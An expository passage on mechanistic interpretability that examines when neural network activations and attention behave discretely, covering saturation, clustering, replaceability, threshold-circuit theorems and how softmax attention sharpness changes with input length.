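# When Neural Network Internals Behave Discretely and When They Do Not

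## What it means for a continuous network to behave discretely

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The network computes with real numbers, so a unit can take the value 0.3, 0.31, or anything in between. Training depends on this continuity because it calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and a unit that could only jump from 0 to 1 would provide no slope to follow.

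People nevertheless often describe trained networks as if they were digital machines, saying that a feature is present, a gate is open, or a group of units computes an AND. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported parts of an image-recognition network that implement AND, OR or XOR over visual features. Such a description can fit some units in a network but not others. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. Some memory cells in these networks turned on inside quotation marks. Another cell started each line at a high value and fell gradually until the line break. Describing cells as on or off captures nearly everything about how the quotation cells behave, but almost nothing about how the line-length cell does.

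The same problem arises for ordinary computers. Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that "everything really moves continuously", and that it is a convenient fiction to treat a light switch as always definitely on or definitely off. The fiction works for some machines because their states are too far apart to confuse and because small errors do not grow, so a fairly accurate reading of the state now gives fairly accurate knowledge of it many steps later. Engineers build computers to have both properties, but a trained network might have both, one or neither.

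### The parts of a network and the tests that researchers run on them

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, called its activation function. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps every number to between 0 and 1, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. The ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the GELU is a smoothed version of it. The neuron's output for a given input is its *activation*. The word also refers to the vector, or list of numbers, that a whole layer outputs.

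Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as the vector for the input token plus everything that the layers so far have added:

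$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately, while attention carries information between positions. An attention head gives a score to each position available to it, and the softmax function turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into positive weights $e^{s_j}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$ that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average information from those positions and adds the result to the stream. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which blend all three positions. If the scores are multiplied by ten, the top position gets a weight of more than 0.9999. The same formula can therefore blend positions or effectively pick one, depending on how far apart the scores are.

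Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for *features* instead, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in activation space. An activation vector is then approximately a sum, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the direction of a feature and $\alpha_i$ its strength. There can be more features than dimensions if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Barez and colleagues regard this picture as a useful approximation in some settings, with known counterexamples. Because the strengths $\alpha_i$ are real numbers, the picture doesn't settle whether features behave discretely. A feature is *switch-like* if its effect depends only on whether it is on or off, and *graded* if its size carries information that the network uses.

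The usual tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or *latent*, is zero on most inputs. The training objective produces those zeros by penalizing active latents. Some versions also add a hard cutoff. The JumpReLU variant, for example, sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and otherwise leaves its value unchanged. Because the zeros come partly from the SAE's training and design, they are weak evidence that the feature acts as a switch in the network itself.

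A *circuit* is a set of connected components within a network that carries out a task. In the image network that Olah and colleagues studied, one neuron detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom of its field and windows at the top, which could be described as "wheels AND windows". Suppose, for illustration, that the neuron computes ReLU(wheels + windows − 1). If both inputs are always 0 or 1, this is exactly AND, because the output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. But if the inputs are graded, a wheel signal of 2 with no windows gives the same output, 1, as a wheel signal of 1 and a window signal of 1. The formula matches AND only when the inputs are 0 or 1, so describing the neuron as AND assumes that its inputs take only those values.

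Researchers test whether part of a network matters by *ablating* it, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) set the whole output of the last MLP in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, to zero. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 16.9%. One neuron in that MLP looked like a master switch, because it fired for 94.7% of tokens when seven other neurons were all silent and for 0.5% when all seven were firing. Ablating that neuron alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so a neuron can have a clear on/off pattern and still have little effect on the model's predictions.

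An *interchange intervention* runs the network on one input while setting an internal activation to the value it has on another input. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", for which the model's top predictions were "quiet" and "a". Replacing the last position's vector in one run with the vector from the other shows how much of the difference in output that vector accounts for. An advantage over ablation is that the inserted value is one the network actually produces, whereas the activation may never naturally be zero. Interchange interventions are also the basis of causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simpler model is true of a network.

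### Five meanings of "discrete"

*Saturation* is the condition in which a function such as softmax or a sigmoid is near its limiting values, so that changing its input hardly changes its output. For example, if a sigmoid neuron has a single input with a weight of 1, inputs of 0.5 and 1 give clearly different activations of 0.62 and 0.73. With a weight of 20, the same inputs give 0.99995 and 0.999999998. Both are almost exactly 1, so the difference between the inputs is almost lost. The larger weight narrows the middle of the curve but doesn't remove it. Inputs between about −0.11 and 0.11 still produce activations between 0.1 and 0.9, and the neuron is more sensitive in that range, with a maximum slope of 5 instead of 0.25. Whether the neuron is saturated therefore depends on its inputs as well as its weight.

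Karpathy and colleagues measured saturation in LSTMs, recurrent networks whose memory cells have sigmoid gates that control what each cell keeps, takes in and outputs. They called a gate saturated when its activation was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and recorded how much of the time each gate spent in each range. Many gates in the upper two layers were close to binary, while those in the first layer mostly stayed in between, which the researchers struggled to explain. A gate can be saturated and still almost never switch. Several of the gates that control whether a cell keeps its contents were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells worked as nearly perfect integrators, adding up whatever continuous amounts arrived.

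The other way treats the network as a whole. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) define the saturated version of a network as the limit its output approaches when a growing constant $c$ multiplies all the weights, as in the sigmoid example's step from 1 to 20. They then compare the network's internal vectors with those of a copy whose weights are 1,000 times larger. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, so the network already behaves much like its limit. But cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, and the score for a large vector can be close to 1 even when a small part of the vector differs.

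*Clustering* means that activations gather around a few separate values with little in between. One can detect it by recording an activation over many inputs and plotting how often each value occurs. Merrill and colleagues did this for the number of positions that attention heads attend to, in small transformers pushed to their saturated limit. The plot had one peak near 1 and another near 41, the average number of positions available, so most heads either picked out one position or averaged over all of them. In one of the two models, a few heads lay between the peaks. Clusters may also come from the data. A neuron that follows its input smoothly will show two peaks if the inputs are all very short or very long sentences, so the plot is worth repeating on broader inputs and on an untrained network.

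A network has a *flat response* where its output barely changes when an activation changes a little, whereas clustering concerns the values that activations actually take. Janiak and colleagues measure flat response by moving in a straight line between two activations. Let $A$ and $B$ be the residual stream vectors after the first layer for two prompts. They insert the mixture $A + \alpha(B-A)$ into the run on the first prompt, for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and record the distance $d(\alpha)$ between the resulting output and the original one. If a plot of $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ stays low, jumps and then levels off, it suggests two flat areas with a boundary between them. If the plot is a straight line, the network may respond evenly everywhere, or both prompts may lie in one flat area, because dividing by a tiny $d(1)$ stretches a tiny change to full height. Flatness also doesn't always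 mean that something has snapped to a value, since the output is perfectly flat along any direction that has no effect on later layers.

*Replaceability* is the degree to which an activation can be rounded to a few values without loss of performance. Let $Q$ be a rule that rounds an activation $a$ to one of $m$ values, $f$ the network, $L$ the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and $D$ a stated distribution of inputs $x$ with their correct outputs $y$. Then the cost of rounding is

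$$R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L\big(f_{a \leftarrow Q(a)}(x),\, y\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L\big(f(x),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $f_{a \leftarrow Q(a)}$ is the same network, run with the rounded activation in place of the original and everything after it computed from there. The nearer $R$ is to zero, the more replaceable the activation. With $m = 1$ every value becomes the same constant, which is just ablation, and an activation that the network never uses will pass even that test. A small cost at $m = 2$ therefore means something only if the cost at $m = 1$ is large. It also matters how many activations get rounded at once, since errors that are harmless one at a time may add up over thousands of neurons.

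Rounding activations after training is also a different experiment from training with the rounding in place, because a network trained with rounding can adapt to it. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an autoencoder that rounds its hidden activations to one bit and is trained with an estimated gradient, since rounding removes the true one. The autoencoder's success shows that the activations it encodes can be represented in binary, but those activations may still be graded.

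Every network that runs on a computer has finitely many states, because computers store each activation in a fixed number of bits. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer had about $2^{165{,}000}$ states. Since this is true whether a network's units act like switches or dials, the way to distinguish them is to ask whether two or three values would work as well as the 65,536 patterns of a 16-bit number.

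In the last sense, a network has a *discrete inventory* if it works with a definite list of separate features, whether or not each one is on or off. The common check is to train a sparse autoencoder, replace the real activations with its reconstructions, and measure how much of the model's performance survives. This tests whether the list is sufficient, but not whether it is the list the network actually uses. There is reason to doubt that it is, because the researcher chooses the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. Barez and colleagues also list known failures of the method, including features that duplicate, split or absorb one another and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. Better evidence would be a list that reappears on retraining and stops growing when the dictionary gets larger.

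### Cases in which the meanings come apart

A few invented cases show that the five do not always occur together, so a histogram with two peaks is not enough to establish the rest.

Imagine a neuron that is at 0 when a text mentions no price and between 0.9 and 1 when it mentions one. Half the texts mention a price, and their activations are spread evenly over the upper range. The activations cluster tightly, with two values, 0 and 0.95, accounting for 99.8% of the variance. But a later layer reads the price from the exact position within the upper range, where 0.9 means zero dollars and 1 means a hundred. Rounding the neuron to its two values turns every price into fifty dollars. The typical error is then about 29 dollars, no better than always guessing the average. Two values can therefore stand in for this neuron when detecting whether a text mentions a price, but not when determining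 which price, because that information is in the 0.2% of variance that rounding removes.

Suppose an activation is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the rest of the network only checks whether it exceeds 0.5. Rounding values below 0.5 to 0 and values above 0.5 to 1 doesn't change the network's output. The activation is fully replaceable even though its values don't cluster, and a researcher who looked only at the histogram would call it continuous. However, the rounding threshold has to be 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would give the wrong result for the fifth of inputs whose activations fall between 0.3 and 0.5. The histogram doesn't show where the threshold belongs, so a researcher has to examine how the rest of the network uses the activation. If another part of the network used the activation's exact value, it would no longer be replaceable, even though its values would be the same.

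Balogh found a mixture of this kind in GPT-2 Small. He used eight neurons from the last MLP to predict two things about each token. The neurons' on/off values predicted whether the token was in the quarter for which the MLP departed most from a simple linear formula as well as their full values did, with 79.2% correct against 78.8%. The full values were better at predicting the size of the MLP's output, explaining 36% of the variance against 22% for the on/off values. He concludes that the MLP makes binary decisions about continuous signals.

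The second comparison is more solid. In the first, a predictor that always answered "no" would be right about 75% of the time. The eight neurons added about four points to that, with or without rounding, so there was little accuracy for rounding to remove. The test also fed the neurons' activations to a separate predictor and did not run GPT-2 with rounded activations, so it does not measure $R$. The clean switching pattern that Balogh describes did not reappear in the two larger GPT-2 models he examined.

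A hypothetical network that estimates what fruit is worth from exactly three features, redness, roundness and size, has a discrete inventory because the list is closed and its items are separate. Each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, and the network adds them up with fixed weights. No value is saturated or clustered, the output responds evenly to every change, and rounding the features to 0 or 1 would ruin the estimates. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues describe are a similar real example. Each neuron in the family prefers curves in one orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, the active neuron gradually stopped responding while the neuron for the next orientation took over. One can list the neurons, but the angle of a curve that lies between two preferred orientations shows only in how strongly each neuron responds.

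Saturation and clustering can each occur without the other. The sigmoid neuron with a weight of 20 is saturated on the inputs 0.5 and 1, but it maps both to the same end of its range, so its outputs form one cluster and give later layers no useful information about which input it received. A linear unit that copies an input that is always 0 or 1 has two perfect clusters and no saturation.

### A yes-or-no task and a smooth mechanism

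Many tasks are discrete by nature, such as deciding whether the brackets in a text match or whether a number is even. Giving the right yes or no answer to every discrete input does not prove that a network gets there by discrete steps, so correct answers can't replace most of this measuring. *Analog Versus Discrete Neural Networks* (DasGupta and Schnitger, 1996) contains a theorem that shows this.

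In the theorem's task, a network receives a string $x$ of $n$ bits and a string $y$ of $n^2$ bits, and answers yes or no. It should answer yes if the square of the number of ones in $x$ is at least the number of ones in $y$. For example, if $n = 3$ and $x = 110$, the square is 4, so the answer is yes when at most four of the nine bits of $y$ are ones. DasGupta and Schnitger compared two kinds of network on this task. In one, every gate is a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches zero and 0 otherwise. In the other, the gates use a smooth curve such as the sigmoid, and a final threshold turns the result into yes or no.

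Two gates are enough for the smooth network, because a smooth curve bends, and near any point where it bends it contains a small piece of a parabola. Write $s$ for the number of ones in $x$ and $\gamma$ for the curve, and pick a point $a$ where the second derivative $\gamma''(a)$ is not zero. (For the sigmoid, $a = 0$ will not do, since the curve is straight there for an instant, but $a = 1$ will.) The first gate computes $\gamma(a + s/L)$, where $L$ is a large constant. By Taylor's formula,

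$$s^2 \approx \frac{2L^2}{\gamma''(a)}\left[\gamma\!\left(a + \frac{s}{L}\right) - \gamma(a) - \gamma'(a)\,\frac{s}{L}\right]$$

Each term on the right is a constant, the output of the first gate, or a multiple of $s$, so the second gate can form this expression as a weighted sum, subtract the number of ones in $y$ and compare the result with a threshold. The approximation error is of order $n^3/L$. If $L$ is a large enough multiple of $n^3$, the error stays below a quarter, and because the exact difference is a whole number, an error that small cannot change the result of the comparison. The construction needs only a curve that is three times continuously differentiable near $a$, and weights that grow no faster than a power of $n$.

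Threshold gates cannot match this, because DasGupta and Schnitger prove that a network made of them needs a number of gates that grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, whatever its depth. They go through the gates one at a time, fixing some of the input bits so that each gate outputs a constant while the answer to the question remains open. Each gate requires fixing at most a constant fraction of the bits in $x$ that are still free. If the network had too few gates, they would all be constant while some bits were still free, so it could not give the right answer for every setting of those bits. The bound is almost tight, since threshold networks with only slightly more than $\log n$ gates can do the task.

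The first gate of the smooth network is discrete in hardly any of the senses above. It works on the bend of the curve, away from both ends. Its activation takes $n + 1$ almost evenly spaced values inside an interval whose width shrinks like $1/n^2$. These values do not cluster around two points, and rounding them to two would destroy the count of ones that the gate is meant to square. The mechanism also requires high precision, because the second gate multiplies the first gate's output by a number of order $n^6$, so noise of order $1/n^6$ is enough to spoil the answer. Such a mechanism lacks the property that Turing thought essential to discrete machines, that small errors stay small.

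The theorem proves that a smooth solution exists, but not that training would find it, and the precision such a solution needs is a reason to doubt that it would. The smooth network's advantage in size is also modest. DasGupta and Schnitger note that if the inputs count towards a network's size, smooth and threshold networks are equivalent for Boolean functions, up to a polynomial increase in size and a constant factor in depth. Maass, Schnitger and Sontag, in *On the computational power of sigmoid versus boolean threshold circuits*, likewise found that at any constant depth, smooth and threshold networks of polynomial size with polynomially bounded weights compute exactly the same Boolean functions.

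That equivalence can mislead someone trying to explain a network as much as it reassures them, because a diagram of logic gates can agree with the network on every possible input and still describe a different mechanism. For strings of a million bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so the diagram would need on the order of 20 gates where the network has two, and none of them would correspond to the network's squaring gate.

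## Saturation of attention and activation functions

DasGupta and Schnitger's two-gate network works only because its first gate operates on the curved part of its activation function. If training tends to push networks away from such regions and towards saturation, such mechanisms should be rare, and a discrete description would be a reasonable first guess for any trained network. Merrill and colleagues argued in 2020 that training pushes transformers towards saturation, and that the effect appears mainly in attention.

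### Saturated and hard attention

*Saturated attention* gives equal weight to all positions that tie for the top score and none to the others, so scores of 3, 3, 1 and 0 produce weights of ½, ½, 0 and 0. *Hard attention* gives all the weight to a single position. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) defines this as the first of the tied positions, so the same scores produce weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Without a tie for the top score, the two kinds of attention are the same.

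Softmax turns into saturated attention when its scores grow without limit. Let $s^*$ be the top score, and multiply every score by a constant $c$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{cs^*}$ gives

$$\frac{e^{c s_j}}{\sum_k e^{c s_k}} = \frac{e^{-c(s^*-s_j)}}{\sum_k e^{-c(s^*-s_k)}}$$

As $c$ grows, the term for every position below the top score shrinks to zero, while the term for each position with the top score stays at 1. If $m$ positions tie for the top score, the weight of each approaches $1/m$.

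Multiplying all of a network's weights by $c$ has this effect because an attention score is the dot product of two vectors, a query computed at the position that attends and a key computed at the position it attends to. Both grow with the weights, so for a fixed input to the layer the score grows at least as fast as $c^2$. For example, multiplying the weights by 1,000 turns a score gap of 0.001 into a gap of 1,000. In the limit, a head that averaged over positions with slightly different scores attends only to the position with the highest score, or averages over several positions if they tie exactly for the highest.

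Under saturation, the sigmoid and tanh become step functions, as the sigmoid with a weight of 20 nearly did. ReLU does not, because doubling a positive input doubles the output. A later normalization step can remove this common factor, but the neurons' outputs keep their relative sizes. GELU approaches ReLU as its inputs grow. Saturating a transformer therefore makes its attention weights discrete but leaves its MLP neurons graded.

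The output of a saturated head can also take many values. A head that averages evenly over 1,000 positions can output any of 1,001 values for the fraction of positions that hold a given token. At least one bracket-counting circuit relies on this kind of average over its context.

### From growing weights to saturation

Merrill and colleagues begin their argument with the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. They examined 104 checkpoints from the training of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million weights, and found that the norm grew almost exactly in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. The norm also grew in smaller transformers that they trained themselves.

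A simple picture accounts for the square root. If each update $\delta_t$ is perpendicular to the current weight vector $\theta_t$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|\theta_{t+1}\|^2 = \|\theta_t\|^2 + \|\delta_t\|^2$$

When the updates all have the same length, the squared norm rises by the same amount at each step, so the norm grows as $\sqrt{t}$. T5 roughly fits this pattern, although its updates grew slightly longer over time. The cosine similarity between its updates and its weights peaked at about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards zero.

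The next premise is that growth leads to saturation. Merrill and colleagues prove that a network converges to its saturated version if all its weights grow without limit at the same rate. Growth confined to one part of the network could leave the attention scores unchanged. In T5, the direction of the weight vector nearly stopped changing, as equal rates would require. But growth in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ is slow, since making the norm 1,000 times larger takes a million times as many steps. The proof concerns the limit of endless training and doesn't estimate how close a finished model gets to it.

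To find out, they compared networks with copies whose weights had been multiplied by 1,000, using 100 sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts. For randomly initialized networks, the cosine similarity between original and copy was about 0, except in T5, where it was higher. Pretraining raised the similarity in all four models tested. In the final layer, it reached at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa, which had scored 0.94 one layer earlier. BERT scored lowest, and they suggest that it fell below RoBERTa because its pretraining was shorter. Their own small models, with 38 million weights, scored 1.00.

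The claim that trained transformers are approximately saturated is stronger than these results support. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees between the vectors, and 0.65 to an angle of 49 degrees. The comparison also didn't measure how well the enlarged copies predict text, which anyone replacing soft attention with discrete choices would need to know. The small models are also hard to explain by norm growth, because they saturated more fully than T5 after only five passes over small datasets. Merrill and colleagues mention size, initialization, optimizer and training objective as possible reasons for the difference.

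### What a saturated transformer can compute

If the approximation were good enough, a large body of theory would apply, much as automata theory applies to recurrent networks that settle into a few states. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith prove that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate saturated transformers with floating-point values. These circuits use AND, OR and threshold gates. Their depth does not depend on the input length $n$, and their number of gates grows at most polynomially in $n$.

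The proof shows that every vector in such a transformer fits into a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. A function of so few bits has only polynomially many possible inputs, so a shallow circuit can look up its value in a table. To simulate an attention head, the circuit computes all the scores and compares them in pairs to find the maximum. It then sets the vectors at positions with lower scores to zero, adds up the remaining vectors and divides by the number of ties. Of these steps, only the addition needs threshold gates.

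Hard attention is weaker than saturated attention because constant-depth circuits with only AND and OR gates can simulate it. These circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains more ones than zeros, but a saturated transformer can, using a single head that averages over the whole string.

The result depends on limited precision, as did the comparison between smooth and threshold gates. A transformer that stores exact fractions could represent a 1 at position $i$ as one over the $i$-th prime number. The denominator of the sum would then determine the entire input, and if the next step could be any function, one layer could recognize any set of strings. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith consider this construction unrealistic, so they restrict the values to floating-point numbers.

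Their proof does not cover ordinary softmax, because it requires the attention weights to stay short when written in bits, and the exponential function doesn't guarantee this. A high cosine similarity also doesn't establish that the theorem applies to a real model, because a small difference between two vectors can change the answer from yes to no if the answer depends on that difference.

### Forces for and against growth

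*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li et al., 2023) studies a much simpler model, with one attention layer followed by a fixed readout. Because the readout is fixed, each token in a training example is useful to a definite degree for predicting the right label, and moving attention to the most useful token lowers the loss. Softmax never gives that token all the attention, so larger attention weights always lower the loss a little more. The paper proves that the norm of the attention vector $p$ grows without limit under gradient descent, provided that the other tokens in each example are equally useful.

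The direction of $p$ matters too, because it determines which token wins. With a single training example, $p$ approaches the direction of the shortest vector that satisfies

$$p^\top(k_{\text{best}} - k_t) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every other token } t$$

where $k$ stands for a token's key. This is the max-margin solution, the one that separates the best token from the rest most widely. With more examples, training can settle on tokens that are better only than their close competitors. This mechanism leads to picking one token, so it doesn't explain heads that average. It also assumes that nothing holds the norm back.

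Most training limits norm growth with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. If decay shrinks the weights by a fraction $\lambda$ per step and the perpendicular updates have a fixed length $s$, the norm levels off where the two effects balance, at about $s/\sqrt{2\lambda}$, instead of growing as $\sqrt{t}$. Whether attention is saturated then depends on that level. Merrill and colleagues tested decay by training small models for one pass over a dataset, which may be too short to reach a plateau. They report that strong decay prevents growth, with a threshold between 0.001 and 0.01. They also call growth probable at 0.01, a common default, which is hard to reconcile with that threshold.

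Activation norms can grow without affecting attention. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) reports that the outputs of attention and MLP blocks keep growing late in training. It attributes this to drift in a direction that has no effect, because the next layer normalizes the residual stream before using it. A rising norm is therefore weak evidence of saturation unless attention scores also rise.

Many newer models also normalize queries and keys before multiplying them. *IMU-1* (2026) uses the version

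$$\text{softmax}\left(\gamma \cdot \frac{Q}{\text{RMS}(Q)} \cdot \frac{K^\top}{\text{RMS}(K)}\right)V$$

where RMS is the root mean square of a vector's entries, $V$ contains the information that the head averages, and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. Enlarging the matrices that produce the queries and keys now changes nothing, which removes the original route to saturation. *IMU-1* describes this as preventing saturation, but the formula only limits it. For vectors with 64 entries, scores can still lie anywhere between $-64\gamma$ and $64\gamma$, which is easily enough for softmax to pick one token.

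Growth can also continue through $\gamma$ or similar factors. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model that makes predictions from tables, reports that learned gains kept growing in the model's first in-context learning layer despite the normalization. The developers removed those gains and applied weight decay to the one remaining scale. So the pressure towards sharper attention that Tarzanagh and colleagues found in theory seems to exist in some real models, and engineers treat it as a fault.

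### Longer inputs make softmax less sharp

Whether attention is saturated also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose that one token leads all the others by a score gap of $g$, and that the others are tied. Among $n$ tokens its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-g}}$$

Each competitor gets little weight, but their combined share grows with their number.

| Tokens | Weight of the leader with a gap of 5 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.99 |
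|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 13.8 |

With the same gap between its top score and the others, an attention head can put nearly all its weight on one token in a context of 10 tokens but spread its weight over many tokens in a context of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in context length adds about 2.3 to the gap required to keep the same weight on the top token.

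*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a transformer has a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, its attention scores stay within fixed bounds, so it cannot keep widening the gap between them to compensate for longer inputs. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, and $n$ the length of the input. Every attention weight is then at most $e^{\delta}/n$, which falls to zero as $n$ grows. The proof applies to heads that attend to the whole input at a fixed temperature, the number that divides the scores before softmax. The paper also proves that a large $\delta$ requires large query and key matrices or large inputs to the head, so sharpness depends on the size of the model's parameters, which is a premise of the norm-growth argument.

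A small attention model trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. "Select the maximum" describes this model well on the sizes it trained on but poorly on much larger sets. Researchers who explain a circuit as a discrete selection should therefore report the input lengths on which they tested the explanation.

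### How sharp attention is in recent models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison with enlarged copies, so the evidence on newer models is indirect. The most useful figures may be the score ranges that Veličković and colleagues measured in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. With 4,000 tokens, a gap of 5.7 limits any one token to about 7% of the attention, while a gap of 14.8 allows one token to get 99.8%. A few heads could therefore have picked single tokens. The typical head could not, but it could have come close to a saturated average over a group, since 500 tied tokens that score 5.7 above the other 3,500 would share 98% of the weight.

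Entropy, $-\sum_j w_j \ln w_j$, is a more direct measure. It equals 0 when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ tokens share it equally. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the entropy for a 345-million-parameter model trained on inputs of 8,192 tokens. At that length, the average over heads was 4.44, the entropy of an even spread over about 85 tokens. This could mean that most heads lie between the two saturated patterns, or that just under half the heads attend evenly to all tokens, with an entropy of 9.01, while the rest each attend to a single token.

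Their measurements on longer inputs count against the second reading. When the input grew to eight times its original length, the average entropy rose by 2.63, to 7.07. The entropy of a head that attends evenly to everything would rise by $\ln 8$, or 2.08, and that of a head that keeps picking one token would not rise at all, so the average over any mixture of the two could rise by at most 2.08. At least some heads must have been less focused at the longer length than at the shorter one.

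*From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found that some attention heads always have very low entropy, while the entropy of others varies with the query, so a single label such as "selects" or "averages" won't fit every head. Low entropy can also come from attention sinks, a few tokens that receive a disproportionate share of the attention of many heads. A head with 95% of its weight on a sink counts as sharp even if that token has nothing to do with the query. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces sinks mainly to the dimension of the attention heads and the lengths of the training inputs.

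Counting small weights can mislead in the opposite way, by making evenly spread attention look sparse. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) measure sparsity as the fraction of attention weights below a threshold, and report that attention is sparser for longer sequences. With a threshold of 0.001, a head that attends evenly to 2,000 tokens would count as completely sparse, because each of its weights is 0.0005. The count should therefore be reported with a measure like entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly.

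### Remedies for the loss of sharpness

One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the input. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, uses $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a learned number for each head. The leader's weight becomes

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-sg}}$$

which approaches 1 on long inputs whenever $sg$ is greater than 1. With his illustrative value of $s = 0.43$ and a gap of 5, the weight is 0.94 among 10 tokens, as before, but 0.9996 among 1,000. He chose the logarithm after letting a small model learn a separate factor for each length and finding that the learned factors roughly followed one.

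*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that $\ln n$ is the critical rate in a simplified model. If the factor grows more slowly, all the tokens collapse towards a single direction, and if it grows faster, each token attends only to itself. Real scores need not follow the same rule. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right factor depends on how many competitors lie close to the top score. If $N(t)$ is the number of tokens within a distance $t$ of the top score, including the leader, the critical factor is the largest value of $\ln N(t)/t$. For a leader with a gap of 5, that is 0.46 among 10 tokens and 1.38 among 1,000. Ordinary softmax uses a factor of 1, which is above the first value and below the second, so the leader dominates the short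 input but not the long one. In tests on the language model Qwen-7B-Chat, factors growing roughly as $(\ln n)^2$ or slightly faster gave better predictions than $\ln n$.

Another remedy replaces softmax with a function that can output exact zeros. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses α-entmax, which subtracts a threshold from the scores and sets everything below it to zero. With $\alpha = 2$, a token whose score exceeds every other by at least 1 gets a weight of exactly 1, however many competitors there are. The selection of tokens is therefore discrete, but when several pass the threshold, their weights are still graded. A variant that also adjusts to sequence length reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens after training on sequences of only 64 tokens.

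Sharper attention does not help if it focuses on the wrong token. *SSA* (2025) argues that softmax can collapse onto a token because that token's value is unusually large, whether or not the token is relevant. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) found that attention became more concentrated when the model was given unfamiliar kinds of data, and that flattening the attention did not restore performance.

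Hu and colleagues separated the two problems by asking models to retrieve facts planted in long texts. With ordinary attention, accuracy on the simplest task at 64,000 tokens rose from 1% to 100% when they added a scaling factor that grew with the logarithm of the position, so the model had already ranked the right token highly but spread its attention too widely. They compared two sparse designs that attend to a fixed number of text blocks. Attention entropy barely changed with text length in either design, but at 64,000 tokens one ranked the block with the answer first in at least one layer 98% of the time, and the other 10%.

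## Finite states inside recurrent networks and transformers

Sharp attention makes the choice of positions discrete, but many explanations involve the stronger claim that a network moves among a few internal states according to fixed rules. Researchers have studied this claim longest in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry forward a vector called the hidden state.

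A finite-state machine consists of a finite list of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. For example, a parity machine determines whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. It has two states, *even* and *odd*. It starts in *even*, keeps its state when it reads a 0, and changes state when it reads a 1, so the string 1101 takes it through *odd*, *even*, *even* and *odd*.

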